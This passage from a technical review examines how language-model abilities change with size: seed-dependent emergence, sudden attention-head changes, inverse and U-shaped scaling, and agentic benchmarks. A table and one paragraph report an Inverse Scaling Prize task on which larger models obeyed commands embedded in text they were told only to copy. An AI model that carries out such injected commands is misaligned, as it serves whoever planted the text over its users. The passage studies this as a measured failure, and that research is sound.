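One change with size really was abrupt. In the experiments that varied depth, the group of copies that succeeded at addition first appeared when models went from two layers to three. One-layer models of every width failed at counting on long sequences, though they were nearly perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on. Success seems to need some minimum capacity, but that minimum lay well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

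The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, one with no cut-off. For each test problem, they took the highest loss on any single token of the answer, then averaged these losses over all the problems. They chose the worst token because errors are rare in these long answers, so an average over all tokens would hide a failure, though one could object to this focus.

They also ran a version with real language models. Training even a small one from scratch 80 times is expensive, so they started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

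| Share of MMLU questions in training | Result for the 0.5-billion model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most copies near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All copies around 25% or above |

Guessing would earn 25%, so a score near 0% means that a copy did not produce a valid answer letter. With the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at or above the guessing level. The smaller model's split also appeared in its loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the copies formed a single group (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of the same 80 copies formed one smooth cluster.

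This is good evidence that a split between models can remain under a continuous metric. It is weaker evidence about how abilities appear in normal pretraining, because the researchers damaged a trained model and watched it relearn an answer format. Zhao and colleagues also found that the probability of success changes gradually with size, which a defender of the metric account could cite. That does not help a developer who has only one model, since the model either has the skill or lacks it.

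### How one family's curve can jump or dip

Suppose that a training run either acquires a certain skill and scores 90, or misses it and scores 10. Suppose also that the chance of acquiring it rises steadily over five model sizes. If q is that chance, the average score over many runs is

average = 90q + 10(1 − q)

The first two rows below follow from these invented numbers. The last two show what two developers might see if each trained one model per size.

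| Relative size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acquiring the skill | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average over many runs | 18 | 34 | 50 | 66 | 82 |
| Developer A, one run per size | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Developer B, one run per size | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

Developer A would report an ability that emerges suddenly at size 4. Developer B would report that a model of size 4 does far worse than one half as large, and might look for an explanation in the test or the training data. Both drew their models from the same smoothly changing distribution. If the runs are independent, a family like this shows a single clean jump about 57% of the time and at least one dip about 41% of the time. (In the remaining 2% of cases, every model succeeds or every model fails.)

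Developer B's dip would remain under any metric, because the size-4 model lacks the skill. Retraining a model of that size with other seeds would show how much chance contributed to the dip.

Zhao and colleagues observed a case much like this in small models trained to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the wrong rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Among 80 three-layer models, accuracy on such sentences clustered around 70%. Most of the 80 six-layer models reached 100%, but some followed the wrong rule consistently and scored 0%. A researcher who trained one of those would see accuracy fall from about 70% to 0% and conclude that doubling the depth had caused the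 drop.

Average accuracy over many runs does not always rise steadily with model size either. In the counting task, when Zhao and colleagues kept the depth at four layers and made the models wider, average accuracy fell before it rose. Among the copies that succeeded, accuracy improved with each increase in width. The average dipped because a smaller share of copies succeeded. The researchers give no definite cause for that drop.

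### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind such splits. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved copies from each training run. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size.

One of their tasks was to finish a repeated string, such as predicting the 9 after a sequence that runs from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten training runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between seeds. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up from one checkpoint to the next. Checkpoints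 were normally 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The same happened on tasks such as continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

This variation in timing would explain why the chance of success rises gradually with size. Every run stops after a fixed number of steps. If a model learns the skill at a random step, and that step comes earlier on average in larger models, a larger model is more likely to learn it before training ends. The share of runs that learn the skill can therefore rise smoothly with size even if the skill appears abruptly within a run.

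The sudden gains coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that determine, for each token, which earlier tokens the model draws on. In the repetition task, two heads that had spread their attention roughly evenly began to focus, one on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

To test whether these changes caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy of the model that still failed and replaced only the attention patterns of some of its heads with those from the next copy, which succeeded. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference in performance, and replacing more heads generally raised the probability of the correct token further. The rest of the earlier copy was evidently almost ready to do the task. However, the two copies were saved consecutively, and the researchers had selected the heads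 by their effect on that same probability, so some gain was to be expected.

There is a good metric-based reply to the sudden rise in probability. Probability is continuous, but it is not proportional to loss. If the loss on a token falls in equal steps from 10 to 0, the probability moves like this:

| Loss | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

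On a linear probability axis, a steady rise in log-probability looks like a long flat line followed by a jump. Such a rise could therefore explain part of what the Pythia plots show.

Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with artificial tasks are less open to this objection because they measured the loss itself. In one task, a small transformer reads 16 bits and predicts 16 more, each of which depends on three of the original bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. One drop that the researchers examined closely came when two attention heads learned to attend to the right bits for one output position. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the correct bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once, so the delay had come from having to find those bits.

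More attention heads made this search faster, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. Larger language models usually have more heads. However, a one-layer model reliably solved the 16-bit task, while models with 8 or 12 layers could not do so in 10,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues think stacking attention layers makes a single sparse pattern harder to learn.

Even in Pythia, a test score would not show every sudden gain. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different points in training, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually than the plots for single examples. The examples still shared some important attention heads. In the 410-million-parameter model, the top 16 heads for any two copying examples overlapped, on average, almost five times as much as random sets of 16 would have.

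Such a mechanism may also affect many tests at once. Havlík discusses a rival explanation, which attributes emergent abilities to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from the prompt. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, the model does a simple form of this by finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and predicting whatever followed it.

### How many small jumps add up to a smooth loss

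If skills appear abruptly, the smooth decline of pretraining loss needs an explanation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the loss is smooth because it averages over a huge number of small jumps. Its unit of learning is the quantum, a piece of knowledge or a skill that a model either has or lacks.

In their model, some quanta are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. The k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens

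p(k) = k^(−(a+1)) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. On the tokens that need a given quantum, the loss is h before the model learns it and l afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on all tokens that need a later one. Adding up their shares gives approximately

L(n) = l + (h − l) × n^(−a) / (aZ)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss approaches its floor as a power of model size with exponent a. This is the familiar scaling law, even though each quantum is learned in a sudden jump.

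The average loss can hide a jump almost completely. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia models, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. With that value, the thousandth quantum helps with about one token in 22,000. If learning it cut the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, the average loss would fall by only about 0.0002, though a user whose work depended on those tokens would notice a great difference.

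Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem that behaves this way. It contains 500 subtasks, some much more frequent than others, and each requires the network to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. As the networks grew, they learned the subtasks one after another, roughly in order of frequency and each rather suddenly, while the total loss followed a power law.

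Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler explanation might be that learning is smooth throughout, and that some of the sharp drops could be random, since they had only one training run per size. They also tried to identify quanta by grouping tokens that affect the model's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08, but the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

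*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution (2024)* derives a similar distribution of subtasks from assumptions about the structure of data, but suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, the skills would still be separate but would emerge much less abruptly.

### Attempts to forecast a jump

An abrupt change might still be predictable. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) think that a flat average can hide changes that signal a coming jump. They tested 56 open models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They measured performance with a version of the Brier score that uses only the probability a model gives to the correct option.

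Among models below the threshold, performance on hard and easy questions moved in opposite directions. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then improved, while performance on easy questions improved, got worse and then improved again. These changes roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on easy questions began to improve for the second time. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six multiple-choice tests.

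One of the hard questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow. On average, small models gave a probability of 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one. A model that understands more of the question but still misses the negation can do worse than one that guesses.

To make a forecast, Wu and Lo fit separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the threshold. They then extend both curves, average them, and convert the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the sharp rise that a standard S-shaped fit missed.

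The result is encouraging, but it is far from a forecast. Wu and Lo identified the threshold by eye from the full results, including those of the models above it. They chose a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions because they already expected curves of those shapes. They also defined difficulty by the scores of the same small models whose curves they plotted. Some questions will count as easy only because many of those models happened to favor the right letter, and that advantage will fade in models that tend to pick other letters. The reverse holds for hard questions, so sorting alone could produce part of the pattern. Ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would test this.

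If the pattern holds up, it partly supports the metric explanation. Averaging over questions is part of the metric, and here it made models look stagnant while their answers were changing. But the improved Brier score, which rose gradually on a Persian question-answering test, still rose sharply on MMLU and on arithmetic.

Snell and colleagues take a more direct approach and train the small models on the task. This extra training, called fine-tuning, makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting alone does, and more training examples move the threshold further. They used saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and described the score as flat down to a certain pretraining loss E and rising in a straight line below it. They then fitted the threshold to the amount of fine-tuning data D:

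E(D) = k × (log D)^b + C

where k, b and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

On four tests (MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical), the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the actual loss. In some cases the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. However, under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, an error of 0.1 around a loss of 2 corresponds to nearly a factor of two in parameters. Another limitation is that Snell and colleagues worked with tests on which larger models had already succeeded. Still, the forecasts show that a jump can remain under a continuous metric and yet be roughly predictable from models that score at chance.

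This result fits the metric side's view that small models already contain information about what larger ones will do. But to get that information, Snell and colleagues had to finetune the models, often on several hundred examples of the task. Developers therefore cannot use the method to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### From small models to frontier models

The experiments with many seeds used small models. The largest had 410 million parameters in Baherwani and colleagues' work and 1.5 billion in Zhao and colleagues' work, where it was partly retrained rather than trained from scratch. Repeating a frontier training run even ten times would cost too much, so nobody has measured how much the abilities of frontier models depend on the seed.

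The skills in these experiments were also elementary, and chance mattered less in the larger Pythia models. Every copy of the two largest learned to finish a repeated string, and frontier models are long past that point. Chance could still matter for skills at the limit of what a given model can learn, where siblings are most likely to differ, but this is an extrapolation.

The loss values at these thresholds do not apply to models trained on different text, and Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not have further thresholds. Post-training also weakens the link between loss and ability, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed.

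Post-training may also fix some gaps in ability that arise by chance in pretraining. If a few hundred examples can bring out an ability that a small model does not show when prompted, a developer who notices that a large model lacks a narrow skill can probably train the model to perform it. A gap that nobody has noticed would remain, and an outside tester with only one trained model of each size could easily mistake it for an effect of size.

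## Tests on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling means that the score on a test falls as model size rises over the range tested. This is a stronger claim than saying that a large model lacks a skill that a smaller model in the same family has, which can happen purely by chance in training. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) links the effect to the training objective, with performance on a task getting worse while the models get better at predicting text.

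A single drop in score from one model size to the next is weak evidence that larger models do worse on a task. Suppose five models of different sizes from one family are equally good at the task, and their scores differ only by chance. Of the 120 possible orderings of their scores, 119 include at least one drop as size increases, but only one has a drop at every step. A steady decline that also appears in other model families is hard to attribute to chance, unless the tester searched hundreds of tests to find it.

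In U-shaped scaling, scores fall at first as models get larger, then rise again at still larger sizes. A tester who has only the smaller models can't tell this apart from inverse scaling, because their scores fall with size in both cases.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues collected their examples through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000. Contestants had to submit at least 300 questions with answers, explain why the task mattered, and plot the scores of GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organizers then ran the questions on Anthropic and DeepMind models that contestants could not use, to exclude tasks that exploited some quirk of GPT-3. Because labelling right answers as wrong could also produce inverse scaling, they paid workers to answer a sample from each winning task. The workers agreed with the official answers at least 98%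 of the time.

The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a first or second prize.

| Task | What the model has to do | Competing wrong answer | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its typo | The corrected sentence | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | The usual ending | Strong prior |
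| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | The usual meaning | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat or capitalize a sentence that contains a command | Obeying the command | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Rejecting it | Unwanted imitation |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break an alternating pattern | Continuing it | Distractor task |
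| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | The answer without the "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Rounding to decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would explain a situation | A fact the prompt already gives | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judging it by its outcome | Misleading examples |
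| Repetitive Algebra | Work out a sum after a series of solved ones | The answer to the last solved one | Misleading examples |

A strong prior is something the model has learned so firmly from its training text that it outweighs the prompt. Unwanted imitation happens because the training text is full of human errors, which a better predictor copies more closely. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one, so a model learns it first and answers it instead. Misleading examples are correct, but they fit a wrong rule as well as the right one.

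McKenzie and colleagues assigned these causes mainly by studying the tasks and the curves, and the categories overlap. For instance, reciting a famous quotation could equally count as a distractor task.

The evidence is also uneven. On the contest's Modus Tollens task, accuracy in most model families fell from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. The correct answer to every question is "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" gets full marks without following the argument. The drop may therefore show only that larger models are more likely to answer "no".

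Performance on Prompt Injection followed an inverted U. Very small models could not copy the sentence, and performance improved until training compute reached about 10^21 operations. Beyond that it got worse, as models began to carry out the command inside the sentence. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help. Some of the worst results on Prompt Injection came from models trained this way, and on Resisting Correction the training made performance fall more steeply with scale.

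### Hindsight neglect worked through

Hindsight Neglect shows how a score can fall and then recover. An invented question in the same style runs as follows. Ana can play a game with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. She plays and wins $20. Did she make the right decision? The game's expected value, its average result over many plays, is

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88 dollars

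so the answer is no, even though she won.

The prompt first gives several solved examples, in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. Answering "yes" when the expected value is positive fits these examples, but so does answering "yes" when the player won. The two rules give different answers only on the final question, where a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

Suppose a model guesses on a share g of the questions, follows the outcome rule on a share d, and uses expected value on a share t, with g + d + t = 1. The outcome rule is always wrong on the final question, so

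accuracy = t + g/2

A model too weak to use either rule scores about 50%. A model that can use only the outcome rule scores 0%, although it has learned something the weaker model has not. A model that works out the expected value scores 100%.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran this task on four sizes of Google's PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. Accuracy was 46.7% at 1 billion parameters, 20.0% at 8 billion, 44.8% at 62 billion and 88.3% at 540 billion. If the models always either followed one of the two rules or guessed, which nobody checked, the formula implies that the 8-billion model followed the outcome rule on 60% to 80% of the questions and the largest used expected value on 77% to 88%. According to a comment under *Inverse scaling prize second round winners*, a post on the contest's results, OpenAI later reported the same reversal for GPT-4, which scored about 100%.

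### What a larger model and a different prompt changed

The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. When it was included, only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, scores fell and then rose as model size increased, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On Repetitive Algebra, the score rose with each increase in model size.

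Some of these curves fit the label "U-shaped" only loosely. The 540-billion-parameter model beat the 1-billion-parameter one on only two of the six tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. The smallest PaLM model also trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the others trained on 780 billion, so the first step of each curve reflects a large change in data as well as a change in size.

Wei, Kim and colleagues then tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a solved example with its reasoning written out. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, they also tested a prompt that gave the same example with only its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. It omits Prompt Injection, which uses a different metric.

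| Task | Original prompt | One example added | Same example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 47, 20, 45, 88 | 54, 14, 61, 87 | 55, 57, 91, 97 |
| NeQA | 44, 46, 29, 40 | 54, 55, 33, 62 | 54, 53, 69, 89 |
| Into the Unknown | 50, 50, 36, 37 | 52, 51, 28, 48 | 47, 55, 60, 83 |
| Modus Tollens | 100, 0, 58, 76 | 100, 0, 13, 78 | 100, 99, 100, 100 |
| Redefine | 72, 65, 57, 44 | 69, 65, 65, 65 | 48, 63, 65, 71 |
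| Memo Trap | 55, 34, 31, 40 | 55, 53, 70, 66 | 5, 77, 90, 83 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 87, 42, 52 |
| Resisting Correction | 93, 73, 77, 83 | 96, 89, 97, 98 | 1, 87, 99, 98 |
| Sig Figs | 41, 38, 27, 60 | 40, 34, 31, 73 | 32, 37, 14, 33 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22, 40, 45, 91 | 7, 17, 37, 79 | 2, 46, 51, 65 |

The same four models' scores on Into the Unknown fall with model size under one prompt and rise steadily under another, so inverse scaling on this test depends on both the task and the prompt.

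The choice of example also affects scores. On Pattern Match Suppression, the 540-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% when every question came with the same solved example, but 24.4% when the researchers drew a different one at random for each question. Wei, Kim and colleagues list this task among those on which reasoning restored normal scaling, but in their results the 8-billion-parameter model scored 87% and the largest scored 52%.

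Reasoning did not always help, either. It cut the largest model's score on Sig Figs from 73% to 33%, an early case of longer reasoning lowering a score. The researchers also changed the metric. Under the first two prompts they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but with reasoning they required the model to write out an answer that matched the correct one exactly. This change may partly explain why the smallest model's score on Resisting Correction fell from 96% to 1%. A low score for the smallest model makes any curve look more like normal scaling.

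### Asking large models for short answers

The contest's tasks were designed to make models fail. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for reversals in ordinary benchmarks instead. Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five datasets. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more, by 28.4 points on average. The large models did better on 715 problems, and neither group did clearly better on the rest.

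Hakim suspected that long responses lead large models away from the right answer. The study tested this by giving three small and four large models the 115 problems with instructions to be brief, such as a 50-word limit for a math solution. A third prompt asked for only the answer.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
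| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompt raised the large models' scores by 26.3 points. It reversed the ranking on two of the five datasets, putting the large models ahead by 7.7 points on GSM8K (math word problems) and by 15.9 on the science and technology part of MMLU. Hakim concludes that large models have superior abilities that standard prompts hide. Over all 115 problems, however, the small models stayed ahead under every prompt.

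The study chose its problems because large models had failed them under the standard prompt. This is a serious flaw, since almost any new prompt could have raised the large models' scores. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems under each of two equally good prompts, and its errors under one are unrelated to its errors under the other. Under the second prompt, it will solve about 16 of the 20 problems it failed under the first. Its score on those 20 problems rises from 0% to about 80%, though the second prompt is no better. Real errors overlap more than this, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. The same selection favored problems that small models had solved, and their scores fell a little, as expected.

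The experiment did not include an irrelevant change of prompt, such as a request for a polite answer, which would have shown how much of the gain came from selection. Hakim also did not try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have lowered the large models' scores.

The brief prompt changed the answer format as well as the length. For multiple-choice questions, the standard prompt never asked for a letter, but the scoring program looked for one and marked the reply wrong if it found none. The brief prompt asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation, so some of the gain may have come from replies that the program could read. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, offers a partial check because its standard prompt already asked for only "yes" or "no". On BoolQ, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests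 that these questions need some elaboration. That is possible, but the result would also be expected if answer format drove much of the improvement on other tests.

Hakim also measured reply length, and the results fit poorly with the idea that wordiness causes the errors. If it did, replies should be longer on the 115 problems than on normal ones. The difference in length was statistically significant only on BoolQ, where shorter replies did not close the gap.

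The two reversals depend on very few problems, 13 from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. A 7.7-point lead on 13 problems is a difference of one problem. The "large" group in the experiment also included models with 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the paper's own cut-off of 70 billion, and Hakim acknowledges choosing large models partly because they showed the problem strongly. The original 28.4-point gap is also uncertain, because the text refers to 11 large models but the published list contains only four with 70 billion parameters or more. If there were only four, one model's wrong answer would lower the large group's average on a problem by 25 points.

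Large models could solve many of these problems when the prompt changed, so their failures were not simply due to a lack of knowledge. The experiment does not show that brevity was the reason.

### Smaller models that lead on questions about images

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran 19 open models from four families on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, and compared every pair of siblings on each category of question. For each pair they counted

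net lead = (questions only the smaller model got right) − (questions only the larger model got right)

They reported a case of inverse scaling if the category had at least 20 questions and the net lead was 5 or more, which gave 375 cases. Most are dips as defined at the start of this section, because in 87% of the combinations of family and category involved, accuracy went up and down with size instead of falling steadily.

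The largest net lead came from a jigsaw task with 150 questions, in which the model chooses the missing piece of a picture. Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 45 questions that the 30-billion-parameter model got wrong, and the reverse happened on 9, a net lead of 36. But the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure it is the smaller of the two. When Saxena and colleagues left out all mixture-of-experts models, 193 cases remained.

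Some of the smaller models' biggest leads do not reflect much skill. One task asks whether a camera is moving left or right between two frames. In a rerun, Qwen3-VL's 2-billion and 8-billion models both scored 52%, about what guessing would give, and the 32-billion model scored 24%. To do that badly on a two-way choice, a model has to detect something about the movement and draw the wrong conclusion from it. This looks like the middle of the hindsight-neglect curve. The jigsaw result is different because the 4-billion model scored 84%, so it evidently could do the task.

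A net lead of 5 is also easy to get by chance. If two equally good models disagree on 25 questions, the smaller will lead by at least 5 about one time in five. Nearly half of the 375 cases had net leads of only 5 to 7. When the researchers reran six of the strongest cases on different hardware with the same prompts, the net lead changed by as much as 11 but stayed positive in all six. It also stayed positive when they changed the order of the answer options.

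In the main runs, Saxena and colleagues told the models to answer without reasoning. They then reran both models in every case with an instruction to think step by step. The smaller model's median net lead fell from 8 to 0. In 96 cases the smaller model still led by at least 5, and in 101 the larger one now did. Selection affects these figures, as it does Hakim's, because they cover only cases in which the smaller model had done well under the first prompt. Part of the change also occurred because the smaller models' accuracy fell in 251 cases.

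The leads persisted much more often on some benchmarks than on others, which selection alone would not explain. On BLINK, which tests visual perception and includes the jigsaw and camera tasks, 42% of the cases persisted. On the test questions of MMMU, a set of university-level problems, only 8% did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more when the model has read the image correctly than when it has misread it, but they did not test this.

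### Causes in training, causes in the prompt, and how often it happens

Strong priors and unwanted imitation come from training. Larger models fit their training text more closely, which can lower their scores where that text contains the wrong answer. Memo Trap is the clearest example, because scores fell steadily with size in almost every model family and even GPT-4 scored below chance. Misleading examples and unclear answer formats come from the prompt, so whoever writes it can fix them. Failures on distractor tasks depend on both training and the prompt. They occur when the model has learned the easier task but not yet the harder one, and the prompt does not make clear which to do.

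Even if a new prompt removes the decline, the original prompt did not necessarily cause it. Reasoning raised the largest PaLM from 40% to 83% on Memo Trap, but the tendency to finish famous quotations came from training and would return with the original prompt. Someone choosing between two siblings mainly needs to know whether they can change the prompt. The causes are even less clear in vision-language models, because siblings may differ in training data and, in 104 of the 375 cases, in the type of component that processes the image.

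The Inverse Scaling Prize can't show how often larger models do worse, because contestants looked for failures. Hakim's 7.7% has a proper denominator but includes an unknown number of chance results. The best figures come from Saxena and colleagues, who also report the comparisons that went the expected way. Their 375 cases are 3.6% of 10,434 comparisons, and the larger model led in 75% of the comparisons. After a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, 16 leads for the smaller model remained significant, against 2,478 for the larger one. These rates apply to questions with a single answer, not to the agentic tasks on which smaller models in the same family sometimes win. Reversals were rarest where the difference in size was greatest. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model led the largest by 5 or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

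## Larger and smaller siblings on agentic tasks

Agentic tests usually contain far fewer tasks than question-answering tests, because each attempt takes many steps and costs more. With fewer tasks, chance has more influence on which of two siblings scores higher. A reversal is real if the smaller model would still do better on new tasks of the same kind.

Suppose that a larger model succeeds on 60% of such tasks and its smaller sibling on 55%, and that a tester tries each on 50 independently chosen tasks. On average the larger model completes 2.5 more tasks than the smaller one. The standard deviation of that difference is

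√(50 × 0.60 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 4.9 tasks

so the typical chance variation is about twice the real difference. The smaller model finishes ahead about 27% of the time, and the two tie another 7% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly, the models come out in the wrong order about 31% of the time. With only 20 tasks each, that rises to 37%. Getting it down to 5% would take about 530 tasks each.

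Giving both models the same tasks helps, because an unusually hard task then counts against both. If 10% of the tasks are solved only by the larger model and 5% only by the smaller, the true gap is still 5 points, but a test of 50 shared tasks ranks the smaller model higher only about 18% of the time. Running the same tasks repeatedly helps less, because it makes the scores on those tasks more precise but shows little about how the models would do on others.

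### One family that improves with size and one that does not

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested GPT-5 and 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. Every model received the same system prompt, 30 tasks and eight tools, which search and compare records in a small invented database. The tasks form six tiers of five, and each tier adds a new demand. An attempt succeeds only if the model gives the right final answer, makes the required tool calls and does nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that does not exist.

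The table shows the success rates, in percent, of three siblings from Mistral's Ministral 3 family.

| Tier | New demand | Step limit | 3 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 1 | 72 | 75 | 49 |
| A | Make one tool call | 2 | 88 | 84 | 24 |
| B | Use one tool's result in a second call | 4 | 56 | 84 | 28 |
| C | Choose the next step from an earlier result | 6 | 16 | 56 | 4 |
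| D | Combine several sources and resolve conflicts | 8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| E | Plan under constraints that apply throughout | 10 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| All | | | 42.7 | 55.2 | 18.8 |

In every tier, the largest model did worse than the middle one and no better than the smallest. The Qwen3 family shows the usual pattern, with scores rising from 29.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 33.6% at 1.7 billion, 40.7% at 8 billion, 48.0% at 14 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion.

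Karmakar and Chatterjee's 95% intervals for the two larger Ministral models do not overlap in any tier. On single tool calls, the interval is 78% to 90% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 17% to 32% for the 14-billion-parameter one. But these intervals are too narrow for a general comparison of the models. Each is calculated as if its 125 attempts were independent, although they come from only five tasks, each with five wordings run five times. The models also ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so repeated runs mostly gave the same result. Of the 96 tier scores for open models, 85 are multiples of 4%, the amount that the five runs of one wording together can add to a score.

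The Ministral drop is large enough to pass a stricter test that counts each of the 30 tasks only once. The gap between the two larger models is 36 points, with a standard error of about 12 points under this test.

Another result from the same study does not support the conclusion drawn from it. In tier D, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 4 billion parameters, scored 36% and Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion, scored 32%. Karmakar and Chatterjee take this as a sign that combining sources does not improve steadily with size. However, the intervals of 28% to 44% and 24% to 40% overlap heavily, and the difference amounts to one wording of one task. The models also come from different developers, so even a real gap would be weak evidence about size.

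With five tasks per tier, a single odd task can move a score by 20 points. GPT-5 scored 80% in the tier without tools, while Gemma 4 scored 100% on the same prompts. All nine of GPT-5's failures there were on one task, an incident summary. It mostly failed because it paraphrased the source in technical terms that the keyword-matching program did not match. Karmakar and Chatterjee deny that this is an artifact of their setup, since smaller models did well on the task. But a program that checks for particular words can penalize a model for its vocabulary rather than for a lack of skill. Over all 30 tasks, the two models scored about 60% each, and GPT-5 had a clear lead only in the hardest tier, where it scored 10% and Gemma 4 scored 0%.

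### How prompts and reasoning changed the AgentFloor scores

In one of the hardest tasks, the model must put together a purchase and submit it by calling a tool. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral made the right calls to find the answer, but wrote it out as text instead of submitting it. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction to call the submission tool, Ministral went from succeeding in none of five attempts to succeeding in all five. Gemma 4, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still failed every attempt with the same instruction, because they went wrong before the submission step.

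A second prompt told models to plan, then act, then submit. It lowered the overall score of all four models that received it, by 5 points for Gemma 4, 6 for the largest Qwen3, 14 for Nemotron and 33 for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral. In the transcripts, Ministral followed the instruction not to use tools while planning, but then gave a written answer without moving on to the next stage, which may explain why it lost so much.

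That 33-point loss is almost as large as the 36-point gap between the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Ministral models. A tester who used the plan-first prompt with the smaller model and the ordinary prompt with the larger one would have found nearly equal scores.

The reasoning setting also affected siblings differently. Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. The table below shows how switching reasoning off changed scores in tier B, where a model has to chain two tool calls. The last column is the original score plus the measured change.

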